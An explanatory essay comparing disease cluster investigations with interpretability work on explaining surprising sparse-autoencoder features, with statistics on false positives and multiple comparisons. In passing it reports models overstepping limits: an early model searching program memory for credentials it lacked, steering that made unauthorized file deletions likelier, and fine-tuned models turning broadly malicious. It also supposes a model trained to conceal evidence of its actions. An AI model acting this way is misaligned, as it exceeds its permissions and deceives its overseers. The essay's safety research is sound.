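# What disease cluster investigations teach about explaining surprising features in AI models

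## What disease clusters and model features are

A disease cluster is a greater than expected number of cases of the same or related diseases in a group of people in one area over a defined period. Residents, doctors and community groups report suspected clusters to health departments, which try to work out whether the excess is real and what might explain it, but rarely find a cause.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output, face a similar problem. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that responds to some recognizable kind of content. Researchers sometimes find one where nobody expected it, then explain it, often from the same few examples that caught their attention. The explanation may well be right, but it would tend to look convincing even if it were wrong. Epidemiologists have had much longer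 to learn how to deal with this problem.

These explanations have started to matter in practice. Developers cite features in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has turned toward present-day safety work, including tracing unwanted behavior to its root causes.

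### Counting cases

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues guidance for the state and local departments that handle cluster reports. The guidance covers cancer in communities but not clusters in workplaces. In *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns*, Foster, Lavery and colleagues break the definition of a cluster into parts, each of which requires a choice.

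"Greater than expected" means more cases than a similar setting usually has. Related cases are one type of cancer, one family of tumors, or several cancers with a known or suspected link to the same exposure, such as radiation. The mix of ages in the group matters a lot because older people get more cancer. The area can be a county or a census tract, or it can follow the suspected pollution, such as incinerator smoke that drifts over a county line. The period needs a start and an end. Foster and colleagues warn that changing the area can accidentally create a cluster or hide one.

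The expected count is the number of cases the group would have if it had the rates of a reference population, usually the whole state. Investigators work it out one age group at a time, multiplying the number of residents by the state's rate for that age. The CDC's worked example looks like this:

| Age group | Residents | State rate | Expected cases | Observed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 20,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 50 |
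| 50–59 | 23,000 | 0.007 | 161 | 150 |
| 60–69 | 25,000 | 0.010 | 250 | 200 |
| 70 and over | 15,000 | 0.015 | 225 | 250 |
| Total | 83,000 | | 656 | 650 |

The standardized incidence ratio (SIR) is the number of observed cases divided by the number expected, here 650/656, or 0.99. Foster and colleagues calculate the 95% confidence interval as (√observed ± 0.98)² / expected, which gives 0.92 to 1.07. The interval contains 1, so the county as a whole shows no sign of an excess.

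In the top row, people in their forties had 50 cases against 20 expected, an SIR of 2.5, and the same formula gives an interval of 1.86 to 3.24. This is a teaching example, so there is nothing to investigate, but someone who looked only at that age group would see a cluster that doesn't appear in the total. This is one reason to make such choices early. Foster and colleagues tell investigators to choose the reference population before they calculate the ratio.

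Real reports usually involve far fewer people than this. Four cases against one expected case give an SIR of 4 with an interval of 1.04 to 8.88, which is compatible with almost no excess and with nearly nine times the usual rate. Foster and colleagues suggest considering exact statistical methods for samples that small. Even a precise ratio doesn't explain why the excess occurred.

### Features, labels and tools

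A language model converts each token, a word or a piece of one, into a long list of numbers called activations and recalculates that list layer by layer. Interpreting activations one unit at a time often works poorly because a single unit can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular mixtures of units. Neurons remain a viable option, though. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that well-chosen neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search and steer a model about as well as trained methods.

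The common tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to break the first model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies of SAEs and give a common form of the training objective. An encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of h as b + Dz, where b is a constant and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimizes the average of

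‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term measures whether a feature makes sense to a person. Features often do make sense, which is why people use SAEs, but people assign their meaning afterward by reading examples. One concept may also be spread over several features, or a specialized feature may carry part of a broader concept, so an inactive feature is poor evidence that the concept is absent.

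A feature label is a short description that a person or another model writes after looking at the passages on which the feature is most active. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogs features, lists two labels from different labeling models for one feature of the small language model GPT-2. They are "medical terms related to cancer" and "references to different types of cancers and carcinogenic factors". Only the second predicts that the feature will be active on a paragraph about asbestos in old roofs that contains no medical vocabulary, though the two labels sound interchangeable. Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature description "a hypothesis about its behavior" and class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

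A feature's label describes what the feature responds to. To find out what effect the feature has, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes, or subtract one, and observe how the model's behavior changes. Too large a multiple makes the text incoherent, so researchers must also choose how strongly to steer.

An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, without using a dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train it together with a second model, the reconstructor, which rebuilds the original activation from the description alone. The verbalizer's reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. In their tests, the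 rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The verbalizer produces readable prose about a single point in a text, but some of it is false. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, a verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the themes were more trustworthy than the details, and that a claim was more likely to be true when it recurred across neighboring tokens.

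### What makes a feature surprising

Some features are surprising because of where they appear. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field at a time, such as car maintenance, and the resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out what had changed inside the models, they took the 1,000 of 2.1 million SAE features whose activity had risen most on a set of test prompts, steered with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behavior. They labeled one of the ten "toxic persona" based on the examples that activated it most. It was active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. The label is surprising because faulty car advice has no obvious connection to a toxic character. The feature's effect on misalignment is less surprising,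 since they had selected the ten features for that effect.

Other features are surprising because they affect behavior in the opposite direction from what their labels suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an episode in which an early version of the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in the memory of a running program. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Turning the feature up strongly suppressed the search, often because the model stopped and refused. Turning it down also suppressed the search, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means.

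A stranger result from the same tests was that steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, more likely, while steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less likely. (These directions came from contrasting stories about emotions, not from an SAE, but they are features in the sense used here.) Anthropic suspects that positive emotion pushes the model to act and negative emotion makes it deliberate first, as rumination does in people. The amount of written deliberation before acting changed in the direction this explanation requires, which gives it some support. But the opposite result, with calm reducing destructive actions and frustration increasing them, would have been even easier to explain using human psychology.

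"Surprising" is also a vaguer word for model features than for disease clusters. A health department can calculate how many cases to expect, but a researcher's expectation about features is usually an intuition that nobody wrote down.

### From a phone call to a factory

Suppose a resident phones the county health department to report that four people on two neighboring streets, one of them a child, have had leukemia in six years. The caller has lived there for twenty years and had never heard of a case before. A closed plant at the end of the road used to coat metal parts and smelled of solvent in summer, and by the time the call is over it is the suspected cause.

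The four patients were noticed first, and the cluster was then defined around them. The area is the two streets where they live, and the six years run from the first diagnosis to the last. Whether a man with lymphoma one street over counts as part of the cluster depends on who is describing it. Epidemiologists call the four patients index cases, meaning the cases that first raised the suspicion.

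Suppose an engineer reads a transcript in which a model, at a user's request, clears duplicate records out of a customer database. One feature is strongly active at the word "remove". The engineer looks up the passages that activate it most and finds a character in a novel burning letters, a news report about shredded files and a forum post on wiping a browser history. "Destroying evidence" seems a fair label. The engineer then finds two more transcripts in which the feature is active during deletions. A colleague remembers that some training tasks penalized leaving temporary files behind. By the afternoon, they have settled on the explanation that training taught the model to hide evidence of its actions, and that it now treats routine cleanup as concealment.

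Perhaps it did, but the feature might respond to getting rid of anything, with burned letters being the most intense examples. A recipe blog's advice to throw out stale bread might activate it at half strength, but nobody checked. Both the engineer and the resident noticed a few striking cases, drew a boundary around them, named the group, and blamed something nearby that had already seemed slightly suspicious.

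Reports can come from systematic scans as well as chance observations. About half of the US health agencies that Foster and colleagues surveyed routinely scan their cancer data for areas with high rates, and Anthropic ran an automated scan of Mythos Preview's training transcripts for features linked to concerns such as deception. A scan can flag cases before anyone notices them, but someone still has to say what those cases have in common.

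A table comparing the terms needs two columns for AI, because a feature can be either the thing that needs explaining or the proposed explanation.

| | Disease cluster | Feature in an unexpected place | Feature with an unexpected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A person with the disease | A passage on which the feature is active | A run in which the model takes the action |
| Population | Everyone living in the area | All the passages the model processed | All the runs, steered and unsteered |
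| Boundary | The area and the years | The model, layer, SAE and activity threshold | The starting transcripts and steering strength |
| Exposure | The solvent from the plant | Something in the prompt or training data | The feature, turned up or down |
| Cause | What actually produced the disease | What actually makes the feature active | How the feature actually changes the action |

The last two columns are easy to mix up, as happens in the engineer's story. In the morning the feature needed explaining, and by the afternoon it had become evidence about why the model deletes things.

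### How far the analogy goes

The analogy is loose in places. A pathologist can diagnose leukemia without knowing what street the patient lives on, but an SAE feature depends on the dictionary used, and another dictionary may divide the same activity differently. There is also no equivalent of a cancer registry, with standard rates for every feature in every kind of text. As a modest substitute, Anthropic's scan flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activity fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, which at least fixes what counts as high.

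In other ways interpretability researchers have it much easier. Decades can pass between an exposure and a cancer, people move away in the meantime, and no health department can expose a town a second time to see what happens. An interpretability researcher can rerun the model the same day with the feature turned down, and may be able to search the training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, verbalizer descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker. Following that lead, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a real cause in faulty training data, where translated English prompts were paired with replies still in the original language. Because such tests are quick, interpretability researchers have less excuse than epidemiologists for leaving an explanation untested.

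Nobody appears to have compared explanations of model features with cluster investigations in print. The closest published argument, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), takes its cautionary example from neuroscience and also mentions psychology's replication crisis. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats AI as an influence on human health. The closest work from epidemiology is Tempest-Walters's *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes detecting risks from patterns in what AI systems recommend and how experts respond, without looking inside the models. Its precedents are John Snow, who identified contaminated water sources without knowing which microbe caused the disease, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's work on smoking and lung cancer. In both cases, the pattern across a population was strong enough to act on before anyone understood the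 mechanism. Cluster investigations belong to the same field but have a much poorer record.

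## How often cluster investigations find a cause

*Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest count of these investigations. It reviewed 428 investigations by US health agencies over twenty years to see whether they had revealed anything about the causes or prevention of cancer. Only one found a clear cause, and doctors already knew about that cause.

### Counting the investigations

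Cluster investigations rarely appear in scientific journals, so Goodman and colleagues searched the websites of state health departments and federal agencies for reports, then phoned or emailed every state to ask for others. They included a report if a state or federal agency had investigated a perceived cancer cluster in a community between January 1990 and September 2011 and made its findings public. They excluded infectious diseases, workplace clusters, and investigations that began with a known hazard, such as a chemical spill, rather than a concern about cancer. If they couldn't tell which had come first, they kept the report.

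The rule for calling a cluster confirmed was fairly strict. The report had to show evidence of a statistically significant increase in the cancer people had worried about, in the group they had worried about. If residents feared a rise in all cancers, an increase in only one cancer in one age group didn't confirm the cluster, but an increase in the total did, even when no single cancer stood out.

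Texas was an exception. Residents there mostly worried about all cancers, but the state usually analyzed each type separately. Goodman and colleagues counted a Texas cluster as confirmed if the state recommended further investigation or observation, which it sometimes did without clear evidence of a raised rate. Texas supplied 15 of the 72 confirmed increases, so the total may be slightly too high. Goodman and colleagues accepted each report's conclusion about whether an exposure explained the cancers.

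| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 428 | |
| Cancer categories investigated | 567 | |
| Confirmed increases | 72 | 13% of categories |
| Reports with some evidence linking cancer to a suspected exposure | 3 | 0.7% of investigations |
| Clear cause | 1 | 0.2% of investigations |

The 13% is a share of cancer categories, not the share of investigations that confirmed a cluster, because one investigation could cover several cancers and "all cancers" was itself a category. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Clusters* page incorrectly gives the total as 576 investigations instead of 567 cancer categories.

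The clear cause was asbestos. Investigators in the Charleston area of South Carolina found a large excess of cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, in a single ZIP code. When they widened the area to three counties, the rate was still four times that expected from statewide figures, and it had been high for more than twenty years. Occupational records showed that 12 of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard. Researchers had already documented the same cancer around shipyards on both coasts, so they learned nothing new about the disease from explaining this cluster. It was really a workplace cluster, but a review of community clusters included it because investigators first noticed where the patients lived.

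The other two links were between childhood leukemia and pollution, at Woburn in Massachusetts and Toms River in New Jersey. Each appeared in only one subgroup of children, and nobody had confirmed either finding elsewhere by the time of the review.

### Earlier decades and workplaces

The federal government's earlier record was no better. From 1961 to 1982, the CDC investigated 108 reported cancer clusters in 29 states and five foreign countries, hoping to find a virus behind them, and found no clear cause for any. Zero out of 108 is compatible with a true success rate as high as almost 3%. In the early 1980s, a separate CDC investigation of a Kaposi's sarcoma cluster did lead to a viral cause. The vast majority of cases developed in people with HIV.

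Minnesota reported in 1990 on more than 500 investigations, six of them full-scale. According to Goodman and colleagues, only one, in a workplace, had an important result for public health.

Workplace investigations have a record much like that of community investigations, although causes should be easier to find at work. Employers keep staff lists, exposures can be far heavier than in a neighborhood, and about a third of known human carcinogens were first identified in studies of workers. *Health Hazard Evaluations of occupational cancer cluster concerns* (Shi, Rinsky and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 174 evaluations from 2001 to 2020 by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which investigates hazards at the request of workers, unions and employers. Investigators decided whether there was a cluster in 158 of these evaluations, and concluded that there was a cluster in seven.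 They did not identify a carcinogen that the workers had been exposed to on the job in any of the seven.

The mix of workplaces that requested evaluations is probably part of the reason. Public administration, health care and education accounted for 63% of the evaluations and manufacturing for 9%. The investigations were also often limited. Investigators visited the site in 22 of the 174 evaluations, took samples in 13 and calculated cancer rates in 14. They therefore seldom compared the observed cases with an expected count before finding "no cluster". More often, they based that finding on the reported cancers being common ones, of several different kinds, with no sign of a shared exposure.

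### Eleven nurses in Massachusetts

A recent investigation included much more thorough testing. At the end of 2024, nurses from the fifth-floor maternity unit of Newton-Wellesley Hospital, near Boston, began reporting brain tumors. Counts varied by source. Ellen Moloney, the hospital's president, wrote to patients about six staff members with benign tumors. CBS News' *Nurses' brain tumors not linked to work environment, Massachusetts hospital says* included one nurse's estimate of as many as ten. Boston 25 News (2026) reported five benign tumors and six "other health concerns".

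According to Sobey's *11 Massachusetts nurses were diagnosed with brain tumors*, the outside reviewer, Stefanos Kales of Harvard, counted 11 confirmed or suspected brain tumors among women who had worked on the unit at some point in 23 years. Nine were benign, including six meningiomas, the most commonly reported brain tumor in the country. The mix of types closely matched the national mix. Tests of air, water, radiation, chemicals and drugs found nothing that could have caused the tumors. The timing also did not fit exposure to a carcinogen, since most solid tumors in adults take at least ten years to appear after exposure and three of the six meningiomas had appeared within seven.

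Kales concluded that a true workplace cluster was very unlikely. The state health department, working with the federal workplace safety agency, also found nothing to suggest a common cause. The nurses' union told Boston 25 News that it did not consider the testing definitive and was continuing its own investigation.

Kales is probably right, but the argument as Sobey reports it lacks an expected count. Nobody can say whether 11 tumors is too many without working out how many women passed through the unit in those 23 years and how many tumors such a group would normally have. The comparison with the national mix doesn't help, since a unit with twice the usual number of tumors could still have the usual mix. The tests also measured the building as it is now, but the two women with malignant tumors had first worked there about twenty years before their diagnoses.

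### Rothman and Neutra

Epidemiologists have long argued about whether investigations like this one are worth doing. At a national conference on disease clusters in Atlanta in 1989, whose papers appeared in 1990, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman gave a keynote address against studying individual clusters as a way to learn about disease. Goodman and colleagues list the reasons:

- A single cluster is too small for useful research.
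- The definition of the disease is often vague, or takes in several different diseases.
- Investigators choose the population after they have seen the cases.
- Nobody has properly defined the exposure, if anyone has named one at all.
- Publicity makes it difficult or impossible to collect unbiased data.

Reported clusters can combine different diseases, and many have no suspected exposure. *The Cancer-Cluster Myth* (Gawande, 1999) describes a famous childhood cancer cluster in McFarland, a farming town in California, where eleven children had nine kinds of cancer. Of the 48 brain cancer clusters in Goodman and colleagues' review, 24 had no suspected exposure. The suspected exposures for the rest fell into 35 categories, including radio towers and animal viruses.

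Raymond Neutra, who investigated clusters for the state of California and gave the reply, was hardly more hopeful about finding causes in neighborhoods. Neutra had calculated that for a carcinogen to raise the rate of a cancer sevenfold, people would have to take in 70% of the maximum tolerated dose over a full year, or the equivalent. That can happen in chemotherapy and in some jobs, but in a 1990 paper that Gawande quotes, Neutra called it "very rare for most neighborhood and school settings".

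But Neutra thought that health departments should respond anyway. In *Cancer Cluster Investigations*, a 2014 report on a workshop about new methods, Goodman, LaKind and colleagues cite his view that agencies need trained staff who can promptly look into both the disease and whatever in the environment is worrying people. They add that an inquiry can uncover a hazard worth fixing even if the hazard is unrelated to the reported cancers. In its 1990 guidelines, the CDC similarly asked agencies to protect their relations with the community without using too many resources.

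These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Rothman asked whether individual clusters teach scientists about disease, and the later tallies mostly support his answer. Neutra asked what a public official should do when someone calls about a suspected cluster. Alan Bender of the Minnesota health department held both views. He told Gawande that cluster investigations were an "absolute, total, and complete waste of taxpayer dollars", and also that "you can't just kiss people off". Minnesota had become so good at answering callers that it had gone three years without needing a formal investigation.

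### Why so few causes turn up

The simplest explanation for the low rate is that few reported clusters have a common cause. But the rate would also be low if many had one that investigators couldn't find, and the tallies aren't enough to fully distinguish these possibilities.

Small populations are a large part of the problem. Suppose a neighborhood would normally have one case of some cancer, so that four cases are just enough for the CDC's interval to exclude 1. If a local hazard tripled the rate, four or more cases would appear only about 35% of the time, and investigators would miss the hazard the other 65% of the time. With 100 expected cases, the same test would detect even a 30% increase about 80% of the time.

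Exposures are even harder to determine. Cancer registries routinely record where patients live now, not where they lived when the exposure would have happened, and some patients were exposed elsewhere before moving to the area. The boundaries of a reported cluster also tend to follow social ties, which may have little to do with where the pollution spread. Goodman and colleagues suggest rebuilding residential histories from commercial directories. In a Michigan study of bladder cancer, one such directory matched 71.5% of patients' and controls' own accounts, which is much better than assuming they had always lived at their current address.

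The results also depend on which clusters were investigated and which investigations were reviewed. The review left out infectious diseases and workplaces, where investigators have had their best results and made nearly all the famous discoveries, such as the link between vinyl chloride and a rare liver cancer. Gawande reports that 1 to 3% of cluster alarms lead to an expensive on-site investigation, and that media, politicians and angry citizens decide which, so the clusters investigated aren't necessarily the most promising. US agencies may receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries a year, so the 428 public reports probably represent 1 or 2% of the inquiries made over the same period.

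Many other investigations were never published. New York has done many that it does not release, and Kansas, Nebraska, North Dakota and Vermont usually answer inquiries by phone, by letter or at public meetings. Goodman and colleagues doubt that these unpublished investigations include successes, and they are probably right, because a health department that finds the cause of a cancer cluster has little reason to keep quiet about it. One department that couldn't share its reports said it had done more than 300 investigations over a few decades without finding a cause. If the other unpublished investigations are similar, the true success rate is even lower than the published one.

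More money alone would probably not have changed much. States with the resources for deeper investigations were no more likely to reach definite conclusions than states that produced only a few reports.

### What a positive result is worth

A low rate of real causes also affects how much to believe an investigation that finds one. Suppose that 1 cluster in 100 has a cause that investigators could find. (This is more than twice the rate in the review, although with only one success in 428 the true rate could be as high as 1.3%.) Suppose too that their test detects 80% of these causes (its power) and gives a false positive for 5% of clusters without one.

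Out of 10,000 clusters, 100 have a findable cause, and the test detects 80 of them. The other 9,900 don't, but 495 of those test positive anyway. That makes 575 positive results, of which 80 are real:

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

So a positive result means a 14% chance of a real cause, even though the test sounds quite good. The answer depends heavily on how common real causes were to begin with:

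| Share with a findable cause | True positives per 10,000 | False positives per 10,000 | Chance that a positive is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 428 | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

If 1 cluster in 100 has a cause, a perfectly sensitive test would raise the chance that a positive result reflects a real cause only from 14% to 17%. Cutting false positives from 5% to 1% would raise it to 45%, and a second positive result from an independent test of the same quality as the original would raise it to 72%. In a small neighborhood, where the power might be 35%, the chance falls to 7%.

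A false positive rate of 5% is also optimistic for a typical cluster. It assumes that the investigators run one test, chosen without looking at the cases. Investigators who try several cancers and several suspected exposures until they find an association have a much higher rate.

### No tally for model features

Interpretability doesn't appear to have a counterpart to the review of 428 investigations, one that counts how many explanations of features researchers have proposed, how many of those they tested on new examples and how many survived. The values in the table's first column are therefore unknown for model features. If half of all proposed explanations are right, one that passes a test of this quality has a 94% chance of being right. If 1 in 100 is right, the chance is 14%. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether half or 1 in 100 is closer to the truth.

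Some published numbers can be mistaken for a confirmation rate. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 features and kept the top ten, but this 1% isn't a success rate, because there would have been a top ten whatever the results. The 138 studies in Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey aren't a count of explanations, since one study can contain hundreds of feature labels or none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to a confirmation rate because they checked their verbalizer's claims, but checking whether a passage mentions a certain king is much easier than checking why a model deleted a file.

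Published successes are a poor guide to the missing number, as the cluster record illustrates. Only five of the 428 investigations came from scientific journals, and one of those five was a study of Woburn, one of the three places where a report linked cancer to an exposure. Someone who read only the journals would have concluded that one investigation in five finds a link, when the figure for all 428 was less than one in a hundred. Five is a tiny sample, but interpretability researchers are in much the same position as that reader. They see the explanations that made it into papers and system cards, and rarely hear about the ones that others tried and dropped.

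Investigations should find a cause more often for features than for disease clusters. A cluster can be a coincidence with no common cause, whereas something in the model's input and weights always accounts for a feature's activity. Most of Rothman's complaints are also less serious for features, because researchers can collect thousands of passages instead of four patients, they can often search the training data for a suspected cause, and publicity doesn't alter a model's activations.

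The complaints that still apply are about vague definitions and choosing the population after seeing the cases. The engineer who labeled a feature "destroying evidence" made both mistakes. Neutra's point also applies, so a safety team that finds such a feature should investigate it even if most such investigations find nothing, because ignoring a real problem could do harm.

Starting a tally would take little work. A team could log each explanation on the day someone proposes it, and keep the entry even if they later abandon the idea. They would need to settle what counts as one explanation, to avoid the same confusion as between 428 and 567. They would also need a rule like Goodman and colleagues', which judges the claim as people first made it. If the "destroying evidence" feature turned out to respond to throwing away stale bread, the team should record a failure, even if "getting rid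 of things" then proved to be an excellent label. A team that logged 200 explanations and saw 20 of them hold up could put its rate at roughly 6 to 15%, which is precise enough to choose a row of the table.

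## How chance and method produce convincing patterns

Few cluster reports meet the conditions for a 5% false positive rate, because someone usually notices the cases first and then draws the boundaries around them.

### Painting the target afterward

Epidemiologists call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a joke about a Texan who fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and claims to be a crack shot. The mathematician John Venn told a similar story in 1866, about a man who fired at a barn door and then chalked a target around the hole. The holes are real, and so are the cases in a cluster report. The mistake is to calculate the odds of hitting such a small target when the shooter would have drawn it wherever the bullet landed.

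Suppose a state has 1,000 districts that each expect 2 cases of some cancer over five years, and nothing in any district raises the risk. Independent cases at a constant rate follow the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k cases is e⁻²2ᵏ/k!. The chances for 0 to 6 cases add up to 0.9955, which leaves about 0.0045 for 7 or more. Across 1,000 districts, an average of 4 or 5 will therefore have at least 7 cases by chance alone.

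Each of those districts has an SIR of at least 3.5. Seven cases against two expected give a CDC interval of 1.39 to 6.57, so even a careful analyst who looked at one district alone would call the excess significant. If the state tracks 20 equally rare cancers, about 90 combinations of district and cancer will show an excess this large by chance. People already watch their own districts, and only those who see something phone the health department, so these excesses can come to light without anyone deliberately searching all 20,000 combinations.

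The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025, and a district would need 12 cases to pass. This removes almost all the false alarms, but it also makes real hazards much harder to detect. If a real hazard tripled the rate in one district, the district would reach 7 cases 39% of the time and 12 cases only 2% of the time.

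### Flying bombs and the size of the squares

During the Second World War, many Londoners thought that German V-1 flying bombs were landing in clusters, which might have meant that the Germans could aim at particular neighborhoods. The actuary R. D. Clarke checked this in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* (1946). Clarke divided 144 square kilometers of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits in each, finding 537 in total, an average of 0.93 per square.

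| Hits in a square | Squares expected by chance | Squares observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

The fit is remarkably good. Some squares had four hits while 229 had none, and that is simply what random scatter looks like.

The single square in the bottom row had seven of the 537 hits, since the other 575 squares account for 530. The chance of seven or more hits in a given square is about 1 in 18,500, and someone who lived there might reasonably have felt singled out. But with 576 squares, about 3% of random maps would contain a square with at least seven hits, so this map is only mildly unusual.

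Clarke had deliberately picked an area where the average density of hits barely varied. The scatter was random from one square to the next, but the density varied across London because the Germans aimed at the center and many bombs fell short, to the south and south-east. The fit would therefore have been much worse over the whole city.

Geographers call this dependence on the chosen areas the modifiable areal unit problem. If we merge one of the unlucky districts, with 7 cases against 2 expected, and eight neighbors that have 16 cases between them, the total is 23 against 18 expected. The SIR falls to 1.28, with an interval of 0.81 to 1.85, and the cluster disappears. If we instead divide the original district into quarters, and its seven cases are scattered at random, there is a 28% chance that at least one quarter will hold four or more of them, an SIR of 8 or higher.

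Changing the years has much the same effect because, as Foster and colleagues point out, the period affects both the observed and the expected count. One of their examples, that some patterns follow a water distribution system instead of a census tract, suggests a better way to draw a boundary. Investigators can draw that boundary from a map of the pipes without knowing where any patient lives.

### Counting every window

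Bonferroni's correction needs a fixed list of comparisons, and it is too strict when the comparisons overlap, as circles of different sizes on a map do. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff published a better method in 1997, the spatial scan statistic. It searches areas of many sizes and then works out how impressive the best one is, given the size of the search:

1. Center a circle on one district and expand it in steps until it takes in half the state's population. Each step is a separate window. Do the same for every other district.
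2. For a window with c cases against e expected, in a state with C cases in total, calculate the likelihood ratio (c/e)ᶜ × ((C − c)/(C − e))ᶜ′, where c′ = C − c. (The second exponent is the number of cases outside the window.) The ratio is high when a raised rate inside the window fits the data much better than a single rate everywhere. A window with no excess scores 1.
3. Keep the window with the highest ratio.
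4. Scatter the same C cases across the state at random, in proportion to the expected counts, and repeat the entire search. Keep only the highest ratio. Do this 999 times.
5. Rank the real map's highest ratio among all 1,000. If it comes 30th, the p-value is 0.03.

The fourth step is the important one because each random map is searched for its best window as freely as the real map was. In the example with 2,000 cases in 1,000 districts, a district with seven cases has a log likelihood ratio of 3.8. About 99% of random maps contain at least one such district, so if that were the best window in the state, the p-value would be about 0.99. Ten neighboring districts with 40 cases against 20 expected have a lower SIR, only 2, but a higher log likelihood ratio, 7.8, because a doubling is much less likely to occur by chance when the numbers are larger.

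Scan statistics have limits. Circular scan windows are a poor fit for pollution that follows a river. A scan for one cancer also doesn't account for the other 19 that someone might have scanned for, although an analyst who has kept a list can easily correct for those.

### When nobody recorded the search

The scan works because someone can write down the search and rerun it on random maps. The resident who reported four leukemia cases on two streets can't do that. The resident would probably also have called about three brain tumors on one street or five breast cancers at the local school, and nobody knows how many other patterns would have prompted a call.

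Suppose the chance of four leukemia cases on those two streets was 1 in 10,000. If that was the only pattern that would have prompted a call, it's strong evidence against chance. If any of 1,000 independent, equally unlikely patterns would have prompted one, the chance of at least one occurring is about 10%. With 10,000 such patterns, it's 63%. Investigators can't tell from the four cases how many patterns would have prompted a call.

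Although the resident made only one comparison, the comparisons they would have made if the cases had fallen differently also count, because any of them could have prompted a report. If an investigator asks the resident to list those comparisons afterward, the list will be a guess, and probably too short. No formula can correct for an unknown number of comparisons, so the investigator needs cases that played no part in the report.

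### A million places to look

An SAE with a million features has many more places to look for a pattern than a map of 1,000 districts. Suppose an engineer wants to explain a worrying transcript and counts a feature as a match if it is active at the crucial word and its label fits the suspicion. If each meaningless feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing that check, about 100 will match on average. This average holds even if the features tend to be active together, although the matches will then come in bunches. The engineer needs only one match to tell a convincing story, but if ten other features really are involved and all ten pass, only 9% of the 110 matches are real.

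One in 10,000 probably understates the chance of a coincidence as well. The engineer who settled on "destroying evidence" would presumably have accepted "guilt", "secrecy" or "fear of being caught" just as readily, and could have tried other words in the transcript if "remove" had shown nothing. Each acceptable alternative raises that chance, and hardly anyone records these alternatives.

The same filter would leave about 210 chance matches among the 2.1 million features that Wang and colleagues searched. But they selected features by their steering effects rather than their labels, and a meaningless feature is much less likely to pass that test.

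A researcher could correct for a million comparisons by dividing the threshold by a million, but that would hide weaker features that matter. Brain imaging researchers have faced this problem for years. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) recommends fading out results below the threshold instead of deleting them. In one of its examples, the usual picture showed a single active region on the right side of the brain, and the faded version also showed weaker activity in the matching place on the left. Interpretability researchers could similarly publish the full ranked list of candidate features with the threshold marked. Readers could then see whether the highlighted feature stood out or ranked 40th of 100.

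### Which unit to count

A researcher first chooses a layer, a dictionary size and often a particular training run. These choices can affect which features appear, much as the choice of area can affect which disease clusters appear. For example, a larger dictionary might split one feature for getting rid of things into separate features for shredding, deleting and throwing out food. Trying several dictionaries and reporting the one with the most striking feature is like redrawing district boundaries to produce a more striking cluster.

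Even the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting values, can change the result. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures how likely a feature is to reappear, as a closely matching direction, in another independently trained SAE. The stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones each matter little and respond mostly to rare surface details of the text. Although the individual unstable features differ between runs, together they cover a similar part of the activation space each time. An engineer who retrains the SAE and can't find "destroying evidence" again should trust the label less, even if the activity behind it is real.

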